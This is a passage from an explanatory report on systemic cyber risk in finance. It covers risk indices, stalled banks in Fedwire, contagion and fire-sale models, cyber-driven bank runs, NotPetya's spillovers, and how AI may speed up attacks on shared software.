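A is the adversarial component, the general level of attack activity. Each firm has a technological component T, which measures how likely it is to have an incident, and a financial component F, which measures how much an incident there would damage the system. Because the index multiplies T by F, a well-defended large bank can matter more than a poorly defended small one. For example, a small bank with T = 0.5 and F = 1 adds 0.5 to the sum, while a large one with T = 0.25 and F = 40 adds 10.

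Baker and Lee estimate each component separately:

- For A, they trained a neural network on a little over 300,000 cyber incidents between 2012 and 2024 to forecast how many will occur in the United States each month. The forecast rises with geopolitical tension, with ransomware and other malware worldwide, and in months with more public holidays, when security teams are short of staff.
- For T, they took 51 security ratings from two commercial firms, condensed them into a few measures, and added each firm's size and past incidents to predict its incidents in the next quarter.
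- For F, they used two scenarios. In the first, a bank receives payments for a day but cannot send any, and F is the share of other banks, weighted by size, that run short of reserves. In the second, a firm has to sell part of its assets, and F is the loss to others that hold the same assets.

The predictions for T work fairly well. Given one firm that went on to have an incident and one that did not, the model ranks the first as riskier 85% of the time. This falls to 77% among the largest tenth of firms by revenue, which dominate the index. Five banks account for most of the index in the payment scenario, and 25 firms account for the vast majority of it in the asset scenario.

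To include suppliers, Baker and Lee gave each one an F equal to the sum of its clients' F values, weighted by how much each client depends on it. They had data on about 12,000 links between 121 suppliers and some 800 financial institutions. Microsoft makes up more than half of the supplier index, followed by Google, Cisco, Apple, SAP and Salesforce. The top-ranked suppliers are also roughly those with the most published security flaws over the past five years. This may be partly because more people look for flaws in popular products.

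Microsoft's share depends heavily on how the links are weighted. The products in the data range from cloud hosting and databases to Google Maps and web analytics, and a bank could lose its web analytics for a month and still make all its payments. The index also adds up the damage from firms that fail one at a time. Baker and Lee describe it as a rough measure of expected loss, so it averages over all cases, whereas expected shortfall covers only the worst ones. If a flaw in Windows stopped five large banks on the same day, the damage could be well above the sum of five separate failures, because each bank would also stop receiving payments from the other four.

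The model assumes that attackers choose firms by how vulnerable and attractive they are, but know little about how important each firm is to the financial system. Firms that expect to be targets spend more on defence, which in the model exactly offsets the extra attention from attackers. But no firm bears the full harm its failure would do to others, so the most systemically important firms have too little protection. The index would be too low if an attacker chose a shared supplier because of the harm its failure would cause.

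### What AI adds

The scale effect that Adrian and colleagues describe in their International Monetary Fund note depends on speed. An attacker using an old technique against a flaw in shared software can harm every bank that has the flaw, but only if the attacker reaches them all before they fix it.

That condition used to offer some protection. If 1,000 institutions share a flaw and all install the repair after 10 days, attackers who can break into five a day reach 50 of them, causing a run of separate incidents. Attackers who can break into 100 a day reach all 1,000. The flaw and the method are the same in both cases, but only the second is a common shock to the whole group. In the formula, faster attacks raise the share of members hit before the repair, while faster discovery of flaws raises p.

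AI can also put more kinds of software at risk. Adrian and colleagues note that it can find flaws in old or specialised code written in languages that few human attackers know, and many banks still run such code. As an example, they cite Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model announced in April 2026. In the company's tests, it found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, which are the products that institutions are most likely to share.

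The same tests also support the case that shared software can help defenders, since one who finds a flaw first can have it repaired for everyone. Adrian and colleagues accept this, but doubt that defence will fully keep up, because good data, staff and management are unevenly spread. They expect institutions in poorer countries to install repairs later, which would leave them exposed for longer. Software written for a single institution offers some protection because AI is less effective against it, but its makers are often small and slow to issue repairs.

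The note gives no estimate of how much more likely simultaneous failures have become. Its argument is based on the speed of attacks and on how much technology institutions share. The European registers and Baker and Lee's data provide good evidence of shared technology. How far AI has changed exploit and patch times is a separate empirical question.

AI is also becoming a shared component. Adrian and colleagues observe that a few companies supply the most advanced models, and that banks already use AI to detect fraud, manage risk and serve customers. Nagaraj and Lee's result applies directly, rather than by analogy, to banks whose agents run on the same model. Using different models would help, but perhaps not enough. Nagaraj and Lee show that agents with nothing in common can still produce a common shock if they copy one another more when conditions are bad. They say nobody has yet tested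 whether real agents do that.

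## How one stalled bank disrupts the payment system

A bank whose computers fail may be unable to send payments while money keeps arriving in its account. In Fedwire, the US wholesale payment system, a payment takes effect when the system receives the sender's instruction, even if the receiving bank's computers are down. The stalled bank's balance at the central bank therefore grows all day, and the banks expecting its payments run short of funds.

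In *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020) call a stalled bank a liquidity "black hole". They used a year of Fedwire payment data to estimate how many other banks it would leave short of liquidity. Baker and Lee later used the same scenario to build the payment version of their own index.

### Four banks on one day

Suppose banks A, B, C and D each start the day with $40 billion at the central bank. The day has three parts. In each part, A pays $10 billion to B, $4 billion to C and $2 billion to D, and each of them pays the same amount back. Also in each part, B pays C $6 billion, C pays D $6 billion, and D pays B $6 billion. Every bank receives as much as it sends, so all four end the day with $40 billion, after payments totaling $150 billion.

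Now A stalls, and the other three keep paying as usual. By evening A holds $88 billion, more than half the money in the system, and B is down to $10 billion.

B may not be willing to let that happen. Suppose each bank hoards liquidity by stopping payments for the rest of the day once it has sent at least $10 billion more than it has received. B reaches the limit after the first part of the day. C then gets nothing from A or B, reaches its own limit after the second part, and stops paying D.

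| Billions of dollars | Normal day | A stalls, others keep paying | A stalls, others hoard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's closing balance | 40 | 88 | 64 |
| B's closing balance | 40 | 10 | 42 |
| C's closing balance | 40 | 28 | 26 |
| D's closing balance | 40 | 34 | 28 |
| Payments not made | 0 | 48 | 90 |

Hoarding leaves B with more money than usual at the end of the day, at the expense of C and D. If a bank counts as being in difficulty when it has less than $30 billion, then B and C are in difficulty without hoarding, and C and D are in difficulty with it. The number of banks in difficulty is the same, but hoarding makes almost twice as many payments fail and spreads the trouble to D, which did little business with A.

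### A year of Fedwire payments

In 2018, banks sent an average of $2.85 trillion a day over Fedwire. The five most active banks sent about half of it, while the median institution sent less than $1 million. Eisenbach and colleagues had data on the timing of each payment and each bank's end-of-day balance. For each of the five banks on each of the year's 250 business days, they deleted every payment the bank sent and left all other payments unchanged.

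For every other bank they then compared two numbers:

Closing balance after the attack = actual closing balance − payments received from the attacked bank

Threshold = average closing balance over the past 30 days − 2 × its standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the balance usually varies from day to day. A bank whose closing balance falls below the threshold counts as impaired. For example, a bank that usually ends the day with $10 billion, with a standard deviation of $1 billion, has a threshold of $8 billion. If it ends one day with $9.5 billion, including $2 billion from the attacked bank, losing that payment would leave it with $7.5 billion, and it would count as impaired.

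That bank still has $7.5 billion, so "impaired" here means unusually short of money, not out of money. Eisenbach and colleagues chose the rule because outsiders can't see how much money a bank thinks it needs. The rule probably overstates the harm to a bank with far more money than it needs and understates the harm to one whose balance always swings widely.

On average, a one-day attack on one of the five banks impaired about 6% of institutions. The biggest banks mostly pay one another, so the impaired institutions tended to be very large, and their share of the sector's assets was several times higher than 6%. Compared with an average day, the damage was about 11% greater on days that are predictably busy every year, 25% greater on days when the attacked bank had a lot to pay, and 63% greater on the worst day of the year.

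If the attack continued, the other banks' balances would fall further. The total shortfall, meaning the money needed to bring every impaired bank back to its threshold, would grow from $122 billion on the first day to $1 trillion on the fifth. By then, 37% of institutions would have negative balances, which is much more serious than falling below a threshold. This calculation implausibly assumes that everyone keeps paying a bank that has sent nothing for a week.

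A stalled bank disrupts payments much more when banks hold few reserves (their balances at the central bank). Money and Banking's *Cyber Risk, Financial Stability and the Payments System* compares the 2018 data with the attacks of 11 September 2001, which stopped several large banks from sending payments. Before those attacks, banks held $13 billion in reserves and sent $1.6 trillion a day, so each dollar moved about 125 times. In 2018 they held around $2 trillion, and each dollar moved once or twice. A stalled bank in 2001 trapped money that other banks needed within the hour, and the Federal Reserve had to supply a lot more.

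### 38% or 31%

The 2021 revision of the working paper estimates that an attack on one of the five would affect an average of 38% of the network, measured by bank assets. The published article, *Cyber risk and the US financial system* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022), puts the average at 31%.

The 31% is most likely lower than the 38% because it leaves out the attacked bank. In the working paper, the impaired share ranges from 22% to 55% depending on which of the five banks stalls. That range appears to include the stalled bank, and 38% is close to its midpoint. The introduction describes the 38% as excluding the stalled bank, but the part of the paper on longer attacks, which clearly does exclude it, gives a first-day share of only "more than 30 percent". The seven-point gap is also about the share of the sector's assets that one would expect a very large bank to hold.

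This is an inference from the numbers, and changes to the data or method may have contributed. The 31% figure is the better one for how far trouble spreads to other banks.

### What hoarding adds

In the hoarding version of the model, a bank stops paying for the rest of the day once its outgoing payments exceed its incoming payments by more than they did at any point in 2018. This threshold is quite high, so the bank is slow to react.

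Hoarding made the impaired share only about 1% larger. As in the four-bank example, banks that hoard protect themselves and pass the shortage on to others. Hoarding had a larger effect on the value of failed payments, which averaged about three quarters of daily US GDP, excluding the attacked bank's own payments. Eisenbach and colleagues' 2020 conference slides show that the study's headline result, more than 2.5 times daily GDP, is the upper end of the range.

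Comparing payments with GDP exaggerates their size. US output in 2018 was about $82 billion per business day, so 2.5 days of output is roughly $205 billion, or 7% of what Fedwire carries on an average day. GDP counts only final goods and services, while the same dollar can pass through Fedwire several times. Most of the failed payments were also transfers between financial institutions. The economy is harmed more directly when a firm can't pay its supplier than when a bank repays an overnight loan a day late, although the late repayment can also cause losses.

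### Small banks and shared suppliers

Eisenbach and colleagues also ran a reverse stress test. They started with the impairment of one of the five largest participants and looked for the smallest group of smaller banks whose failure to pay would cause it.

Domestic banks with less than $10 billion in assets could do it on 23 of the 250 days, and half the time five or fewer of them were enough. Banks with $10 billion to $50 billion could do it on 101 days. Adding the US branches of foreign banks, which make large payments for their size, raised these counts to 180 and 250 days.

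The result is less alarming than it looks, because a large bank was already close to its threshold on the days when a small missing payment could push it over. On the other 227 days, no group of small domestic banks could impair any of the five, even if all of them stopped paying at once. The test does show that a bank's assets are a poor guide to how much others depend on its payments, which is a problem for supervisors who set requirements by asset size.

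Small banks are unlikely to stop at the same time by coincidence, but the failure of a shared supplier could stop them all. Eisenbach and colleagues used confidential client lists to model the failure of one provider that manages data and systems for large and medium-sized banks. In the model, when none of the provider's clients could send payments, an average of 60% of the sector by assets became impaired. This figure seems to include the clients themselves, so a good part of it comes directly from the provider's failure and only the rest from contagion to other banks.

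### When markets are already in trouble

The 2018 data come from a calm year. In *When It Rains, It Pours* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2025), the same researchers repeated the exercise for 2020, when the start of the pandemic threw financial markets into turmoil. They found that an attack on one of the five largest participants would have done about 50% more damage in late February and early March than in the rest of the year.

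Banks were sending more payments in March, because people trade more when prices swing. The top five banks' share of payments had risen by about 3 percentage points, and their daily payments had risen from about four times their reserves to almost six times. In the hoarding scenario, the value of failed payments in March was nearly three times that of other months.

The 50% increase is the rise from the whole-year average of 40% to the peak, when an attack would have impaired about 60% of the network. From late February to mid-March, the first-day share was closer to 45%, a much smaller increase. These shares aren't comparable with the earlier 31% and 38%, because the later study weights banks by their payments instead of their assets and sets the threshold differently.

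Vulnerability fell after 3 March, while the Federal Reserve was lending heavily and then buying bonds, which added to banks' reserves. Eisenbach and colleagues think the extra reserves made banks better able to withstand a missing payment. The timing fits that explanation, at least for the biggest banks, but the number of institutions that an attack would have impaired kept rising until the end of March, possibly because the new money reached the largest banks first.

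### A real attack on a supplier

None of these simulations can show how banks would really react. The best evidence on that is the attack on a technology supplier that Kotidis and Schreft (2023) studied in *The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System*. They keep the supplier's name and the dates secret but give detailed results.

When the supplier discovered the intruders, it took its systems offline to limit the damage, so its client banks could no longer send payments to Fedwire in the usual way. Kotidis and Schreft compared the change in these banks' payments with the change at banks that did not use the supplier, a method called difference-in-differences. This removes the effect of anything that influenced all banks alike, such as a quiet day in the markets.

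On the first day, which was the worst, the clients' payments fell by 33% in number and 46% in value relative to those of the other banks. This comparison may somewhat understate the fall, because the attack also deprived the other banks of incoming payments, and they may have sent less as a result.

The fall would have been 100% if the clients had waited. Instead, they switched to Fedwire's other ways of submitting payments, which are all slower and more manual. The switch was not smooth, partly because staff needed prior authorisation and had to prove their identity. The Federal Reserve's extra evening hours also helped, raising the value of the clients' payments by 6% on the first day without raising the number. This suggests that the clients prioritised larger payments later in the day. Together, these measures cut the share of all Fedwire payments that the attack disrupted from about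 0.7% to 0.32%.

Both percentages are far smaller than the effects in the simulations. The supplier was a major one, but the giant banks that send most of the money usually connect to Fedwire directly. The event is therefore a good test of how banks behave, but it reveals little about what would happen if one of the top five stalled.

The shortage did spread, though. Kotidis and Schreft measured each unaffected bank's exposure by the share of its incoming payments that normally came from the supplier's clients. For every 1% increase in exposure, a bank received about 0.7% less from those clients on the first day. The effect halved over the following days and disappeared by the last day.

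The exposed banks made up the shortfall in different ways, depending on their size and reserves. The very largest drew on their own balances. Other large banks borrowed from one another, and smaller ones, especially those with few reserves, borrowed from the discount window, the Federal Reserve's standing facility for loans to banks. All of these options cost something, so the shortfall was real, but the exposed banks passed little of it on. They fell behind during the day and caught up in the evening, again helped by the longer hours. In the article's final version, Kotidis and Schreft (2025) add that large banks performed better than small ones.

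### Workarounds, hours and the central bank

The main scenario of Eisenbach and colleagues leaves out nearly everything that helped limit the damage in this attack. In their scenario, the stalled bank sends no payments all day, Fedwire closes on time, and the Federal Reserve doesn't lend.

If A in the four-bank example can send 54% of each payment by hand, the share by value that the supplier's clients managed on the first day, B ends the day with about $26 billion instead of $10 billion, and C and D stay above $34 billion. No bank reaches the hoarding limit while there are still payments to make. Failed payments total $22 billion, compared with $90 billion when A sent nothing and the others hoarded.

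When A pays matters as well as how much it pays in total. If A sent nothing early in the day but still reached 54% later, B would already have stopped paying, and C would follow. The real clients did start slowly each morning, but unlike the model's banks, the banks waiting for their money kept paying, perhaps because the shock was small and they knew they could borrow.

Kosse and Lu reached a similar conclusion by simulation in *Transmission of cyber risk through the Canadian wholesale payment system*. In their worst case, a three-hour attack on one bank impairs seven others within an hour and eventually disrupts 25% of the day's payments by value. The effect is much smaller if the attacked bank has a fallback that lets it keep sending its largest payments.

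A central bank can also change the outcome by deciding which banks may send and receive payments. Other banks would keep more of their money if they stopped paying the stalled bank, but they first have to know which bank it is, and that bank may be slow to admit the problem. Fedwire can make emergency payments on behalf of a bank in trouble, but Eisenbach and colleagues note that it can handle only a limited set of priority payments in time. In 2001 and in the supplier attack, the central bank added or lent money, which works as long as the borrowers can still send payment instructions.

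The omissions do not all bias the estimate in the same direction. The main scenario also leaves out hoarding, customers withdrawing their deposits, and any effect on the many smaller institutions outside the sample. A top-five bank would have far more payments to enter by hand than the supplier's clients had, so it may not reach the 54%.

### When the operator stops

A failure of the payment system itself causes a different problem. No bank can pay any other, so no single bank drains money from the rest by receiving payments without sending any. Balances stay where they are, but banks run out of time to make their payments.

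In August 2023, a technical fault at the Bank of England stopped CHAPS for several hours and held up large payments, including those for house purchases. The Bank restored the system and settled the waiting payments the same day. After the TARGET outage of February 2025, the euro area's central banks kept the system open late to work through the backlog.

Eisenbach and colleagues' measure would have recorded almost no damage in either case, because it uses only end-of-day balances. It would miss, for example, a house sale that fell through at noon. The two outages also provide little evidence about trapped money or hoarding, which occur only when some banks are working and others are not.

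Banks cannot always avoid the disruption by switching to another payment system. Large banks also use CHIPS, a private system that nets payments. If two banks owe each other $100 million and $90 million, only $10 million has to move. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that moving CHIPS payments to Fedwire would add payments worth about three times banks' reserves on average. Banks would not need to hold all of that at once, since they can use money that arrives in the morning to make payments in the afternoon, but this would be harder if any banks started hoarding reserves.

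### The attack on ICBC's American broker

In November 2023, ransomware disabled systems at the US broker-dealer of ICBC, China's largest bank. The firm lost the connection it used to settle clients' trades in US government bonds. Staff reportedly sent settlement details by messenger on a USB stick.

This was closer to the stalled-bank scenario than either central bank outage was, and closer still to what happened to the Bank of New York in 1985. Securities kept arriving, but the firm could not send the instructions needed to deliver them and collect payment. According to press reports, it came to owe $9 billion to its settlement bank, BNY Mellon, the successor to the Bank of New York. The debt was many times the firm's capital. The bond market kept working, and ICBC put money into its subsidiary to cover the debt.

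The model leaves out manual workarounds such as the USB stick, but the rescue depended on a parent company that had plenty of cash and was willing to send it. An independent broker with the same computers and clients would have had to find $9 billion elsewhere or leave BNY Mellon to decide how long to wait.

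## From missed payments to losses, forced sales and bank runs

A payment that arrives a day late may cost the receiver very little. The receiver loses more if the sender never pays, or if it has to do something expensive while it waits, such as selling bonds at a bad price. Economists built their models of unpaid debts, forced sales and bank runs for banks that had lost money, so the models only partly fit a bank that has the money but can't send it.

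### Three banks that owe one another

Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, worked out how much each firm in a network ends up paying when some of them can't pay in full. The problem is circular, because what B can pay depends on what it receives from A, which may itself be waiting for money from B. Their model settles all debts at once. No firm pays more than it has, creditors come before owners, and a firm that falls short divides its money among its creditors in proportion to what it owes them. Each firm's total payment is then:

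Payment = min(what the firm owes, its own cash + what it receives from the others)

Eisenberg and Noe proved that there is always a set of payments that satisfies the formula for every firm, and that under mild conditions there is only one. Stachurski (2022), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems: Properties of Equilibria*, showed that the only real exception is a network in which no firm has any cash. For example, two firms with no cash that owe each other 10 would satisfy the formula if both paid 10 or if both paid nothing.

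Suppose A owes B 10 and B owes C 8. A holds 4 in cash and B holds 3. If A has nothing else, it is insolvent and pays B its 4. B then has 7 and pays all of it to C, which leaves C short by 1.

Now suppose A also owns bonds worth 8, which makes it solvent, but its computers are frozen, so it pays nothing. B has only its own 3 to send, so C is short by 5 until A can pay again.

| | A insolvent | A frozen | A restored |
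|---|---|---|---|
| A has paid B | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| B has paid C | 7 | 3 | 8 |
| C's shortfall | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| B has left | 0 | 0 | 5 |

On the day, the shortfall is five times larger if A is frozen than if it is insolvent, but the freeze hasn't yet caused anyone a loss. Someone could lend B the missing 5 overnight and be repaid when A's computers restart. If A is insolvent, B needs to borrow only 1 to pay C in full, but it will never be able to repay the loan.

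The frozen case breaks one of the model's rules, because A has money but doesn't pay it out. The model also doesn't include time, so it can't show how long B and C can wait. C's contract may allow it to declare B in default immediately. B may be unable to borrow, because lenders may be unable to tell a frozen bank from an insolvent one on the first day.

Clearing passes losses along without adding to them. When A is insolvent, it pays 6 less than it owes. B's owners absorb 5 of that, and C loses the other 1. *Cyber-Financial Contagion* (Leytes, 2026), a simulation of a compromised AI supplier, cites researchers who argue that direct contagion of this kind is unlikely to explain real crises unless something amplifies it, such as fire sales or runs.

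### How many borrowers a bank can lose

Gai and Kapadia (2010), in *Contagion in financial networks*, modelled how one bank's failure brings down others. A bank in their model fails when its losses on loans to other banks exceed the capital it has left:

φ × A > K − (1 − q) × M

- A is what the bank has lent to other banks, in loans of equal size.
- φ (phi) is the share of those borrowers that have defaulted. They repay nothing.
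- K is the bank's capital, meaning its assets minus its debts.
- M is the value of its other assets at their normal price, and q is their current price, which starts at 1.

Suppose a bank has assets of 100, including 20 lent in equal amounts to other banks, and capital of 4. If it has four borrowers, one default costs it 5 and it fails. If it has eight, one default costs it 2.5 and it survives, but a second would make it fail. Contagion can spread widely when a failing bank has, on average, more than one lender that a single default would ruin. That average is the branching ratio, calculated here from balance sheets.

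Gai and Kapadia call the result "robust-yet-fragile". Contagion is unlikely to start, but it can spread extremely widely when it does, because a bank with many borrowers can easily absorb one default and still fail if several happen at once. They therefore think that the fact that banks easily withstood fairly large shocks before 2007 was a poor guide to whether they could withstand later ones.

The assumption that defaulters repay nothing describes a frozen bank quite well for a day or two. But the bank's lenders have no reason to write off their loans, so the threshold matters only if they or other market participants come to believe the money is lost.

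Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, found that dense links between banks absorb small shocks and spread large ones. A simple example shows why. Nine banks have capital of 4 each, and one of them fails:

| Lenders' total loss | The failed bank borrowed from all eight others | It borrowed from only two |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Each loses 2, and none fail | Each loses 8, and both fail |
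| 40 | Each loses 5, and all eight fail | Each loses 20, and both fail |

In the right-hand column, the other six banks survive the large shock as long as the two lenders owe them nothing. The rest of the loss then falls on the two lenders' creditors outside this group.

A single bank's outage is probably a small shock by this standard. A flaw in shared software that ruins several large banks at once could be a large shock, and the links between banks that protect them from ordinary failures would then spread the damage.

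### Fire sales

Banks can also harm each other without lending to each other, if they own the same assets. Gai and Kapadia use a standard price formula for this:

q = exp(−αx)

Here x is the share of all such assets that banks have been forced to sell, and α (alpha) sets how sharply the price falls as they sell. If selling a tenth of the assets lowers the price by 10%, α is about 1.05.

Suppose every bank is like the one above, with 80 in other assets and capital of 4, and a failed bank's holdings, a fortieth of the total, go on sale. The price falls by 2.6%, which costs each surviving bank about 2.1, more than half its capital. The bank with eight borrowers can no longer survive a single default. If a second bank of the same size fails, the total price fall reaches 5.1%. Each surviving bank has then lost 4.1, which is more than its capital, so all of them are insolvent, including those that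 never lent to either failed bank.

These numbers are much too harsh for most real banks. They are based on the assumption that all banks own identical assets and value them at today's price. Real banks carry many loans at close to face value, and they can borrow against good bonds instead of selling them. The example shows that even a few sales can do serious damage when banks have little capital.

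A fire sale is also the most direct way for a temporary shortfall to become a permanent loss. If B in the three-bank example covers its gap of 5 by selling bonds at a 10% discount, it has to sell bonds worth about 5.6. B still loses the extra 0.6 if A pays in full the next morning. A cyber shock could deepen the discount by keeping buyers offline, or prevent the sales by closing the market.

### Cyber runs

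In *Cyber Runs*, Duffie and Younger (2019) asked whether an attack on one large bank could set off runs on several. In their scenario, theft, corrupted data or a lockout affects a bank's wholesale deposits, which are the balances of companies, funds and other institutions. Unaffected customers withdraw their money as a precaution. Customers of a second bank may then do the same because the attacker might be inside that bank too, or because they expect everyone else to withdraw.

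Such a run could be faster than an ordinary one. Long relationships between banks and their customers usually slow a run, but loyalty matters less when a company moves its money to ensure access to it rather than because it doubts the bank's creditworthiness.

Duffie and Younger studied 12 large US financial groups as they stood in the third quarter of 2018. Together these had over $2.8 trillion in wholesale deposits. Nearly $1.8 trillion of that was money customers used for payroll, settling trades and other daily payments. Duffie and Younger treated the whole $2.8 trillion as at risk and compared it with the banks' liquid assets, meaning those they could quickly turn into cash:

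| Liquid assets | Share of wholesale deposits covered | When the cash is available |
|---|---|---|
| Reserves at the Federal Reserve | 25% | Same day |
| Treasuries and government-backed mortgage bonds | 37% | From the next day |
| Other liquid assets, mostly conventional mortgage bonds | 15% | Over about a week |
| Total, before rounding | 78% | |

Duffie and Younger then modeled three hypothetical 30-day runs on an average "money-center" bank, one of the largest banks in wholesale banking. The bank lost 24% of its wholesale deposits in the run that liquidity rules were designed for, 50% in an "adverse" cyber run and 75% in a "severe" one. It had ample cash for the first two. In the severe run it fell moderately short, because 30% of the deposits left on the first day and bonds sold that day didn't bring in cash until the next. They expect the bank could cover the shortfall by borrowing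 against its bonds or from the Federal Reserve, and conclude that the largest banks could survive even a relatively extreme cyber run.

Custody banks, which look after securities for investors, were more exposed than the average bank. Their liquid assets were worth only about half their wholesale deposits. The adverse run would use up nearly all of those assets, and the severe run would need half as much again. The calculation also ignores any fall in prices as banks sell, and it assumes that other firms would keep lending against good bonds. Duffie and Younger admit that these firms might stop, because even a lender with perfect collateral doesn't want its cash stuck in a bank under attack.

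Real runs have also become faster than the severe scenario. In March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day, about a quarter of its deposits. The bank expected another $100 billion in withdrawals the next day, when regulators closed it. That run began with losses on bonds, not a cyberattack, and the bank was smaller and had much more nervous customers than the groups in the study. But it makes 75% over a month look like a fairly mild worst case.

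Duffie and Younger think payments could slow dangerously even if every large bank survives. Withdrawals drain banks' reserves, so the disruption could outlast the attack. Depositors would probably move their money to money market funds that hold government debt. These funds could find enough government debt to buy, but they have no direct access to the Federal Reserve's payment system or intraday loans, and they aren't set up to run payrolls.

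As a safeguard, Duffie and Younger propose an "emergency payment node", a bank that lies dormant until an operational crisis and then makes payments for a fixed list of large firms. It would be costly to keep ready. It could also speed up a run by giving depositors a safe place to move their money, so Duffie and Younger suggest that it pay no interest and limit opening balances.

### When nobody trusts the records

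Duffie and Younger's scenario covers both lockouts and corrupted data, but corrupted data seems more likely to cause a run. If an outage doesn't corrupt data, customers have good reason to expect their balances to be intact when the system returns. Customers of the affected bank can't withdraw money during the outage anyway, and customers of other banks can see that their own accounts work.

Customers lose that reassurance when they doubt the bank's records. They can't be sure how much the bank will say it owes them or how long a dispute would last, and money they have already moved to another bank is largely safe from such a dispute. The bank also struggles to reassure them because its best evidence is the records they doubt. Customers of other banks that use the same software may wonder whether their balances are also wrong, since corrupted data can go unnoticed for months.

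Even a small doubt about a bank can make it sensible to withdraw money. Suppose a company has $100 million in an account that pays 4% a year. Moving the money costs it at most about $11,000 a day in lost interest. If the company sees a 1% chance that 2% of its balance will turn out to be missing, its expected loss from staying is $20,000. That is more than a day's interest, so the company should move its money for the day even though it is 99% sure that nothing is wrong.

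No recorded bank run seems to have started with corrupted balances, so the idea that they could cause one is inferred rather than observed. False information has helped to start a run, though. In June 2014, depositors rushed to withdraw money from FIB, Bulgaria's largest domestic bank, after false claims in phishing emails that it was short of cash. Duffie and Younger cite an account that also mentions another bank's recent failure, which had already made people uneasy. In the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence*, Danielsson (2026) warns that a convincing deepfake could now spread such a story worldwide in seconds, and that the run would begin before anyone could check it.

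### Who paid for NotPetya

The best data on how losses spread from a cyberattack come from outside banking. On 27 June 2017, Russian military intelligence released the NotPetya malware through accounting software that firms in Ukraine used to file taxes. It was meant for Ukrainian organisations but spread worldwide through the Ukrainian subsidiaries of multinationals. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) identified eight large listed firms outside Ukraine and Russia that it hit directly, including Maersk, Merck and FedEx. These firms reported costs of about $1.8 billion.

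Crosignani and his co-authors then compared 233 customers and 320 suppliers of the eight firms with firms of similar size in the same industry and country that had no tie to the eight. The customers' yearly operating profit as a share of assets fell by 1.3 percentage points relative to the comparison group, about a quarter of what a typical firm in the sample earns. By a conservative estimate, the customers lost $7.3 billion in total, four times as much as the firms that NotPetya hit.

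The losses depended on whether a customer had alternative suppliers. Customers with at least five suppliers in the affected supplier's industry had no measurable loss, while those with one to four lost 2.9 percentage points.

Suppliers to the eight firms suffered no significant loss, perhaps because they could still deliver or could sell to someone else. The customers' own customers showed no significant effect either. Losses quadrupled at the first link and then seem to have stopped, unlike a cascade whose branching ratio stays above 1. But small losses spread over thousands of firms would be hard to detect, and the data leave out private firms, hospitals and government agencies.

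The damage stopped there in large part because banks lent to the affected customers. These firms used up some of their cash and borrowed more. In the United States, they drew on credit lines banks had already promised them, raising the share in use by roughly 5 to 8 percentage points. Banks judged them riskier and charged them more, but they were no more likely than other firms to fall behind on their loans. They also didn't cut jobs or investment compared with similar firms. Many found new suppliers within six months, and by 2018 they were more likely to have dropped the suppliers that had failed them.

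Crosignani and colleagues say it helped that NotPetya happened during an economic expansion, when credit was easy to get. The attack also left the banks that provided the credit lines in working order. If an attack stopped the banks, firms would lose their sales and their access to credit on the same day. If the banks were working but already short of cash, thousands of firms drawing on their credit lines would make the shortage worse.

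### Does a crisis need bad timing?

Danielsson, Fouché and Macrae, economists at the London School of Economics, think conditions like these matter more than the attack. Their paper *Cyber risk as systemic risk* (2016) distinguishes the root cause of a financial crisis from its trigger. The root cause, in their view, is excessive risk-taking by financial institutions, often visible as rapid growth in lending. A computer failure cannot cause such risk-taking. It can at most trigger the crisis, and a system that is ready to collapse has many possible triggers.

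Danielsson and his co-authors ask what would happen if a country's cash machines, or even its whole payment system, failed for a few days. In normal times people would see that the problem was temporary, and the failure would be costly and frustrating but would not cause a crisis. It might have caused one on 1 October 2008, two weeks after Lehman Brothers collapsed, when people were turning bank balances into cash and Britain and the euro area may have been only hours from running out of banknotes. An attacker who wants a crisis therefore has to be very lucky with timing, keep hidden access for years while waiting for such a moment, or create the stress in some other way. Danielsson and his co-authors think only the largest states have the resources to do this, and that such a state might do as much harm by financial means, for example with a credible threat to world trade.

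The record so far supports their argument. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Financial Cyber Risk Is Not Systemic Risk*, thought it matched experience when it appeared, and none of the incidents since has caused a financial crisis. The CrowdStrike failure, the TARGET outage and the attack on ICBC's broker all happened when markets could absorb the disruption.

The same argument can be read as a warning about patient attackers. Danielsson and his co-authors estimate that a developed country has a systemic crisis once every 42 years. If the dangerous phase lasts three months, an attack on a random date has about a 1 in 170 chance of landing in it. But an attacker who can stay hidden for ten years has roughly a one-in-five chance of seeing a crisis begin. The Brookings paper by Healey and his co-authors adds that some states may want the disruption for its own sake. Its main example is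 Iran, which attacked nearly 50 large financial institutions in 2011 and 2012, apparently with no plan to steal anything.

Danielsson has since put more weight on this possibility. In his 2026 slides, he still argues that most attacks are contained and that a systemic one needs a "double coincidence" of attack and stress, but he adds that a state can watch for stress or create it. An attack during a crisis is worse, he says, because officials and bank managers are already in emergency meetings and markets take a missed payment as a sign that the bank is insolvent. In the three-bank example, everyone would treat a frozen bank A as bankrupt. He also warns that each attack the system absorbs in calm times makes the authorities more confident about attacks of that size, though the same attack could do far more damage in a crisis.

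Official bodies have moved further from the sceptics' position. The IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) warns that loss of confidence, liquidity strains and fire sales could follow if AI helps attackers hit many institutions at once. Rehn, in *Working together against new AI-enhanced cyber threats*, reports that the ESRB issued a formal warning on 7 July 2026 about systemic risk from the most advanced AI models. Neither shows that an attack could cause a crisis in calm markets, a possibility that Danielsson and his co-authors denied.

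Their case is strong for outages, because it rests on people expecting the disruption to end and trusting the authorities to deal with it. It is weaker for corrupted records, because if several large banks could not say who owned what, nobody could be confident that the trouble was temporary. The attack itself might then create much of the stress that would otherwise have to exist already.

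## Links between government systems and finance

Banks need state records to open accounts and grant mortgages, and governments collect taxes and pay pensions through banks, so a cyber shock could spread in either direction. But most of these links can stay broken for a while before anything else fails, and the percolation and clearing models leave out that delay.

### What each side needs from the other

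| Who depends | On what | What stops first |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | Identity checks | New accounts, replacement passwords |
| Finance | Property and company registers | New mortgages and business loans |
| Finance | Tax and income records | Decisions on loans |
| Finance | Accounts at the central bank | Large payments between banks |
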